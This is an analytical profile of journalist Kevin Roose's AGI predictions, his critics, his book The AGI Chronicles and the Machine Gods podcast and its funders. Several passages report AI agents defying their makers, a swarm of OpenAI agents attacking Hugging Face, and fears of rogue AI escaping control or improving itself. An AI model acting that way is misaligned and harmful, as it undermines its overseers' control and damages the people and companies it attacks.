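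His third reason was that most of the preparations he had heard suggested were worth making even if AGI came late. They included better cybersecurity, modern energy infrastructure and rules against the most serious harms, and society would lose little by making them. He admitted that shortages of energy or chips might slow progress, or that AGI might need new breakthroughs. But if it came early and nobody had prepared, people might notice only when it took their job or drew them into a scam.

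This is his best argument, because it works even for readers who reject his dates. But it works only for measures that would do little harm if he is wrong, and that may not be true of his suggestion that schools put social and emotional development ahead of "soon-to-be-obsolete technical skills". If those skills do not become obsolete soon, pupils who were taught less of them will be worse off.

### The sceptics' case

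The technology critic Max Read replied to the column a few weeks later, in CJR's *Max Read on What 'AGI Is Coming' Actually Means* (2025). He thought AI might be the next printing press, a powerful new way to store and search human knowledge. But he complained that "AGI" has no agreed, measurable definition and makes readers picture a single moment when a monster is switched on. He wanted reporters to describe what AI was already doing in business and politics, and to stop using a term that helps companies raise money.

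Read had an unusually concrete example in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which let OpenAI end the partnership once its board declared AGI. In an earlier newsletter, Read cited a report that the contract defined AGI as the capability to generate about $100 billion in profits. An announcement of AGI might therefore reflect the companies' negotiations more than the technology's abilities. Roose had foreseen an argument over definitions and dismissed it as mostly irrelevant. He may be right when it comes to deciding whether to prepare, but nobody can check a prediction about AGI without settling what the term means.

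Marcus attacked the evidence that the models were improving. He published *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose* on 2 March 2025, twelve days before the AGI column. It responded to an earlier column in which Roose, who had never written code, used AI to build small apps. One app suggested lunches from a photograph of a fridge, and Marcus quickly found a public program that did nearly the same thing. He argued that the AI had presumably trained on such examples, so its success could not show whether it could build anything new. He added that engineers often get the first 80 percent of a solution easily and then struggle for years with the rest, as they had with driverless cars.

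Later that year he was blunter, calling it "delusional" to expect current methods to be close to AGI, in a passage quoted by the blog Daily Planet. He cited Apple research suggesting that even reasoning models break down on problems too unlike those they trained on. The competition scores Roose cites don't fully answer this objection, because contest problems are a familiar type with many published solutions.

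Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make an argument that doesn't depend on Marcus being right about the models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people build useful products with it and reorganize their work around those products. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

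The column has no real reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Nearly all of Roose's evidence was about what models could do, and little of it was about how fast hospitals, courts or insurers would change. He agreed that institutions move slowly but took this as a reason for alarm, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it gives society time to adapt.

### AI 2027, machine consciousness and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Over the next six months Roose wrote about three sets of people with more extreme ideas than his own. In late March 2025 he visited Kokotajlo at his office in Berkeley. Kokotajlo had written "AI 2027", a detailed fictional scenario based on their predictions, with the forecaster Eli Lifland. He drew the steps for Roose on a whiteboard. AI would become a superhuman coder in early 2027, then a superhuman AI researcher by mid-year. By late 2027 or early 2028 it would be improving itself, and superintelligence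 would follow soon after.

Roose gave his own view at the end of the column, reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon and thought the exercise worthwhile. But he was "not convinced" that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he distrusted forecasts of smooth progress. He also quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who said the scenario lacked scientific grounding.

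The scenario's first milestone is not due until early 2027, so it is too early to judge the scenario's accuracy. Roose is most doubtful about the next step, from superhuman coding to more general abilities.

In April 2025 Roose interviewed Kyle Fish, whom Anthropic had hired to study whether its models might be conscious and deserve moral consideration. Fish put the chance that a current AI system was conscious at about 15 percent. In The New York Times' *If A.I. Systems Become Conscious, Should They Have Rights?*, Roose called himself a humanist, said he did not think chatbots were conscious, and approved of the research only if it took nothing away from work to keep people safe.

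Many people mocked the column anyway. Defector's *Only Kevin Roose's Editors Despise Him More Than I Do* objected to his describing AI systems as growing more "intelligent". Mathew Ingram, in *What should we do if an AI becomes conscious?*, thought social media had given a misleading impression of what Roose wrote. Brookings, the Washington think tank, was more measured, observing that the sympathetic interview gave Anthropic's programme a significant boost. Roose publicised the idea behind the programme without endorsing it.

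Roose kept the most distance from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI will end human life. Roose's profile of him, *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, came out on 12 September 2025. When they first met, Yudkowsky told Roose there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. Roose wrote that he didn't take it personally, and in the passage reprinted in DT Next's *DoomsdAI* he called Yudkowsky Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher. Roose himself had written in March that it might be too early to say whether AGI would be good or bad.

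### The forecasts in late 2026

Roose still features the March 2025 column on his website, which features no later Times column. He now describes it there as explaining why people should take "the possibility of transformative AI" seriously, a milder claim than the one he made in the column.

Roose's forecast that a company would claim to have achieved AGI is still unresolved. It runs to the end of 2027, and none of the three main frontier labs appears to have made the plain announcement he described. Some individuals have made the claim, including the novelist Robin Sloan (2026), who declared in January in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that the models had become general enough to be called AGI. A model can be general in that sense without meeting Roose's definition.

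Roose was right about the direction and speed of progress, and mathematics is the clearest example. In July 2025, four months after the column, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The problems were new, so the models could not simply have copied the solutions, as Marcus suspected the AI had done with the fridge app. The result addresses only part of his objection, because these were still contest problems.

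Sceptics still dispute the larger argument. Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026 that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He expects reckless experiments to cause cyberattacks rather than extinction. Superintelligence is a higher bar than the one Roose set in 2025, and the progress in mathematics does not refute Newport's claim.

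Roose predicted that AI would generate trillions of dollars within a decade, so it is too early to judge that prediction. Programmers were already telling him in March 2025 that AI had changed their jobs, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not expect hospitals to change as quickly.

Governments have done more than they had in March 2025. President Trump announced an AI Action Plan that July, though Dispatches described a great gap between the danger of AI and the behavior of those with power over it. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. These measures cover how companies test their models and what they disclose about them, but do little for workers whose jobs disappear, so Roose's complaint about the lack of a plan still has merit.

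He also predicted that the leading companies were unlikely to slow down voluntarily. By September 2026, some of their own leaders wanted others to make them slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

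## Since mid-2026: The AGI Chronicles, Machine Gods and "AI realism"

Roose had left the Times by the time the labs' own leaders began asking for restraint. In a farewell post in June, he wrote that he and Newton wanted to start a company and own what they built, and that Newton's success with Platformer had convinced him that "not all journalists are bad with money". He also wanted a company that "takes AI progress seriously" and is realistic about what powerful AI can do and how it might go wrong.

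Roose called the Times the best news organisation in America and did not accuse it of playing AI down, though that second reason could be read as a complaint about the paper. He was blunter about journalism in general after he left. In its announcement of the new show, NPR (2026) quoted him as saying that most coverage of AI is "either cheerleading or doomsaying".

He closed the farewell post with more advice from Floyd Norris, who had told him that reporters earn the respect of the people they cover by being accurate and fair, not by cheerleading. He also joked that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was his career adviser and had named his nervous excitement a "leap-wobble". It was only a joke, but it shows the familiarity with the industry that had put Max Long off *Hard Fork*.

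Roose is now a contributing writer at The Atlantic and co-hosts the podcast Machine Gods with Newton. Each owns half of the company behind the show, and Platformer remains Newton's separate business, according to Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*. NPR distributes the podcast and sells its advertising. The hosts make two episodes a week, one built around an interview and one around the news. They design the episodes for YouTube first, and NPR plans to put the show on the radio in early 2027. Newton told Flynn and Fischer that radio was one reason they chose NPR, because its listeners include Washington policymakers.

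### The AGI Chronicles

Roose's fourth book, *The AGI Chronicles*, came out on 6 October 2026 and became a New York Times bestseller. It is his fullest account of the frontier labs. He had described Anthropic from the inside in 2023, and the book follows that company, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over about a decade. Roose drew on more than 150 interviews, as well as unpublished company documents and research memos.

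He tells the story largely through a few powerful people who fell out with one another. The Atlantic's excerpt is about the feud between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei and why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. In the publisher's description, on NetGalley's *The AGI Chronicles* page, three parts of the story stand out as new:

- details of the disagreements that led Anthropic's founders to leave
- fresh reporting on the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 and his return
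- an inside account of Google's frantic attempt to catch up

Roose also follows White House officials who struggle to understand the technology, and the San Francisco scene where "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, argue with doomers.

The history of the feud is awkward for Anthropic. In 2023 Amodei justified building AI partly by what less scrupulous people would do if he didn't. But he and his colleagues had added another company to the race to build AGI when they left OpenAI. Anthropic may still have made the race safer, but nobody can settle that from the history, because it doesn't show how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

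The book also bears on whether the labs talk about danger to sell their products. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) introduces him as reminding readers that the executives behind AI have been fighting for a decade or more over whether it could escape human control. None of these labs had a chatbot to sell a decade ago, so it is hard to believe that marketing departments invented the fear after ChatGPT. The early quarrels do not rule out self-interest, because the labs still had to recruit engineers and raise money, and a frightening mission may have helped with both.

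The reliability of each detail depends on its source. Altman and Amodei now run competing companies, and each side has reason to remember the split in its own favour. Memos written at the time are better evidence than recollections, though someone chose which memos to give Roose.

A history built on feuds helps explain why there are three leading labs and why they hurry, but it explains much less about why language models kept improving as companies spent more on chips and data. Google would also have had strong commercial reasons to compete even if Altman and Amodei had stayed friends.

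### Belief in AGI

NPR's title calls the pursuit of AGI "quasi-religious", and KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) describes AGI as both the "holy grail" of machine learning researchers and the source of their biggest fears. Roose had written about religion before, in his first book, about students at an evangelical college, and he had called Eliezer Yudkowsky a doomsday preacher. The religious comparison helps explain why people would spend years on a machine that some of them thought might kill everyone. But it only describes how they hold their belief, which could still be correct.

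The book's publicity is imprecise about what exactly they believe in. The title refers to AGI, but the subtitle uses "an Artificial Superintelligence", a much higher bar. The publisher defines AGI as a system "capable of outdoing humans at almost anything", which could also define superintelligence. KQED sets the bar far lower in places, contrasting AI that finds a recipe with AGI that can write its own recipe, draft a contract and drive the car. Chatbots already write recipes and draft contracts. Max Read complained in 2025 that the term AGI had no agreed meaning, and the book's launch did not supply one.

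### How the book was received

*The AGI Chronicles* earned starred reviews from the trade magazines Publishers Weekly and Kirkus Reviews. Kirkus called it a record of "the strangest decade in our history", in which computational statistics turned into AI "for better or for worse". David Pierce of The Verge said Roose had found the most important story in AI, which was how a few executives and their relationships "somehow came to determine the future of everything".

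Walter Isaacson, a biographer of Elon Musk, praised the book's reporting, its clear explanations of the technology and its sense of "a new world being born". The futurist Ray Kurzweil liked its attention to human culture and thought it gave the context for "the intelligence explosion ahead". Both comments are advance praise written for the publisher to print, not reviews. Kurzweil is also not a neutral judge, since he has spent decades predicting that explosion. He says AI is a product of our own humanity rather than an alien invasion, which contradicts the publisher's description of it as "a new, alien form of intelligence".

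The praise is mainly for Roose's access and storytelling. These don't resolve the doubts of Gary Marcus, or of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that current methods will soon produce AGI or that it would change the economy quickly. Roose's British publisher hardly claims that the book does so. In the blurb on The Nile's page for *The AGI Chronicles*, the publisher describes the book as neither a "futurist manifesto" nor an "academic chin-stroker", and presents it as the story told by people who are building AGI or trying to stop it. That leaves out people who think AGI is a distraction from what AI is already doing.

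### The launch interviews

When the book came out, Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) introduced its interview by saying that the world seemed to be waking up to warnings that rogue AI could escape its creators and kill everyone on Earth. Roose's August 2022 column had mentioned extinction only in passing, but four years later interviewers brought it up before discussing his book.

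"We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths" was the headline of CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, published on 1 October during the publicity tour. The article opens with reports of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, defying the people who made them, which makes it more likely that the sociopaths are the machines. Out of context, the line can sound like a description of Altman and the other executives, especially since Roose had once said he distrusted the people behind AI far more than the technology.

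If so, the remark is a darker version of his 2023 comparison of Sydney to a moody teenager, and it has the same weakness. It conveys well that a system can be pleasant to talk to and still act against its users. But a sociopath has a settled character, and a language model may behave charmingly in one conversation and badly in another without having one.

In late November, the New Yorker Radio Hour episode *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* covered fears of extinction as well as job losses, a possible economic collapse and the fight over data centres in the midterm elections. Roose and David Remnick, the magazine's editor, also discussed Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic had been a small start-up with an anxious staff when Roose visited three years earlier, and was now one of the largest companies in the world.

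### The Machine Gods manifesto

Newton and Roose (2026) set out their shared view of AI, which they call "AI realism", in *Introducing Machine Gods* on 22 October, the week Machine Gods launched. They describe a public debate stuck between sceptics and accelerationists. The sceptics, such as Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender, "begin with the proposition" that language models have critical flaws and will never reach anything like superintelligence. The accelerationists want the government to spread AI as fast as it can, and Newton and Roose place the loudest of them in the wing of the Republican Party around the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

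Newton and Roose write that both camps partly reflect self-interest. An academic who has spent a career on other approaches to AI may dislike the path the industry took, and an investor with a portfolio of AI companies may find any regulation intolerable. Between the two are hundreds of millions of people who want to know what the week's news means for them. Newton and Roose concede that, as these people have noticed, AI has not yet delivered the miracles the labs' chief executives promised. These people also worry about their jobs, chatbots that may harm their children, fake videos, and data centres that companies build near their homes with little public say.

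In the months before the launch, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the industry had warned that AI might soon start improving itself. Employees had left the labs warning of disaster. Newton and Roose promise to take such warnings seriously, because the people issuing them "have been right about a lot of things for a long time". They admit to regular "doomer moments".

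They refuse, though, to be doomer journalists. In their experience, people who worry about AI mostly feel that it is taking away control over their own lives, and covering only crises makes that feeling worse. They want to ask what could go right as well as what is bad. Their examples include messages from listeners who had started building software with AI after hearing the hosts do it, and mathematics, where AI had begun to solve problems that had been open for decades.

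They offer "considered uncertainty" instead of panic or celebration. They believe that nothing is inevitable, that utopia and dystopia both remain possible, and that people's choices over the next few years will decide between them.

### A method or a view?

Much of this is a method that any reporter could adopt, whatever they believed about AI. The hosts say they will tell listeners when they are worried, excited or unsure what to think.

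But the rest is a set of beliefs about AI. Saying that the people warning of catastrophe have often been right means taking a side on their record. Saying that choices in the next few years will determine the future assumes that AI will be powerful enough, soon enough, for those years to be decisive. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that assumption because they expect change over decades, while Yudkowsky would accept the urgency but give people far worse odds. The position is reasonable, and in some ways more cautious than Roose's March 2025 column, but it is not neutral.

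The middle ground also shifts. When Roose described the show to Flynn and Fischer in September, he said "We are not doomers" and "We are not accelerationists". In the October manifesto, the accelerationists remain at one end, but sceptics have replaced the doomers at the other. This is a different dispute, because doomers and accelerationists can agree that superintelligence is coming and disagree about whether to welcome it, while sceptics doubt that it is coming at all. The hosts are much closer to the doomers and accelerationists on that question than to the sceptics. Roose's website jokingly bills Machine Gods as "the official podcast of the Singularity", the moment when AI supposedly begins to advance beyond human understanding.

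The manifesto is only partly fair to the sceptics. Marcus does think language models have flaws that will keep them from general intelligence, and he has long favoured other approaches. But "begin with the proposition" makes his conclusion sound like a prejudice, though he has cited experiments to support it. The description fits Bender less well. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con*, whose subtitle, as Australian Book Review lists it, is about how to fight "Big Tech's hype". She objects to the industry's claims and power, and is not promoting a rival way to build AI.

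Self-interest is a poor test of a claim, because people with a motive can still be right. If it counts against Marcus, it also counts against two journalists with a new company, one of whom has just published a book about AGI and calls AI "the biggest story of our lifetimes".

### The first episodes

The opening episode covered misbehaving AI agents and the government's response, and included a comic item about a "sloppelganger", a sloppy imitation of Roose's book that was taking sales from the original on Amazon. For the second episode, Newton and Roose invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired to tell "their side of the story" and explain what worried them now.

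Booking the fired researchers was a direct way to keep the promise about lab employees' warnings. They know things that outsiders cannot, and they no longer have to please their employer. They may also be angry with it, but a warning can be accurate even if the company had good grounds to fire the person who gives it. Journalists also need to check what the researchers say, as Roose did in his 2024 story with Daniel Kokotajlo's allegation about Microsoft.

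### Who pays for the show

Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism help fund Machine Gods. The hosts also expect to earn money from advertising, live events and some merchandise. They say the funders "will have no influence on our editorial decisions", according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*. Emerson Collective, which Laurene Powell Jobs owns, bought a majority stake in The Atlantic in 2017, so both of Roose's current jobs connect him to Emerson.

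Tarbell is the most contentious of the three. It trains journalists who cover AI and pays for them to work in newsrooms. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes it as close to the AI safety movement and reports that it has pledged to spend the $10 million on mainstream and independent coverage by the end of 2027. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists funders including the Future of Life Institute, which warns of the dangers of advanced AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder whose ties to Anthropic Roose had described in 2023.

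A year before Machine Gods launched, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News that Tarbell had paid the writer of a story about the company, and that the story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes the Semafor report that revealed the complaint. The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, ran a critical article about Tarbell's donors around the same time. Tarbell replied that it kept a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*.

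A fellow at NBC has editors who do not depend on Tarbell's money, but Newton and Roose own the company that takes the grant and also decide what goes on the show, so listeners have to rely more on the hosts' word. The grant probably did not create their views, since Roose was already writing sympathetically about worried lab employees in 2023. But it could make those views harder to revise. If the hosts came to think warnings about AI were overblown, they would have to say so while taking money from an organisation whose donors believe those warnings.

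The donors' interests also differ. The Future of Life Institute criticizes the labs, while Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, where Newton's fiancé works. A listener who hears the show go easy on Anthropic therefore has both connections to consider.
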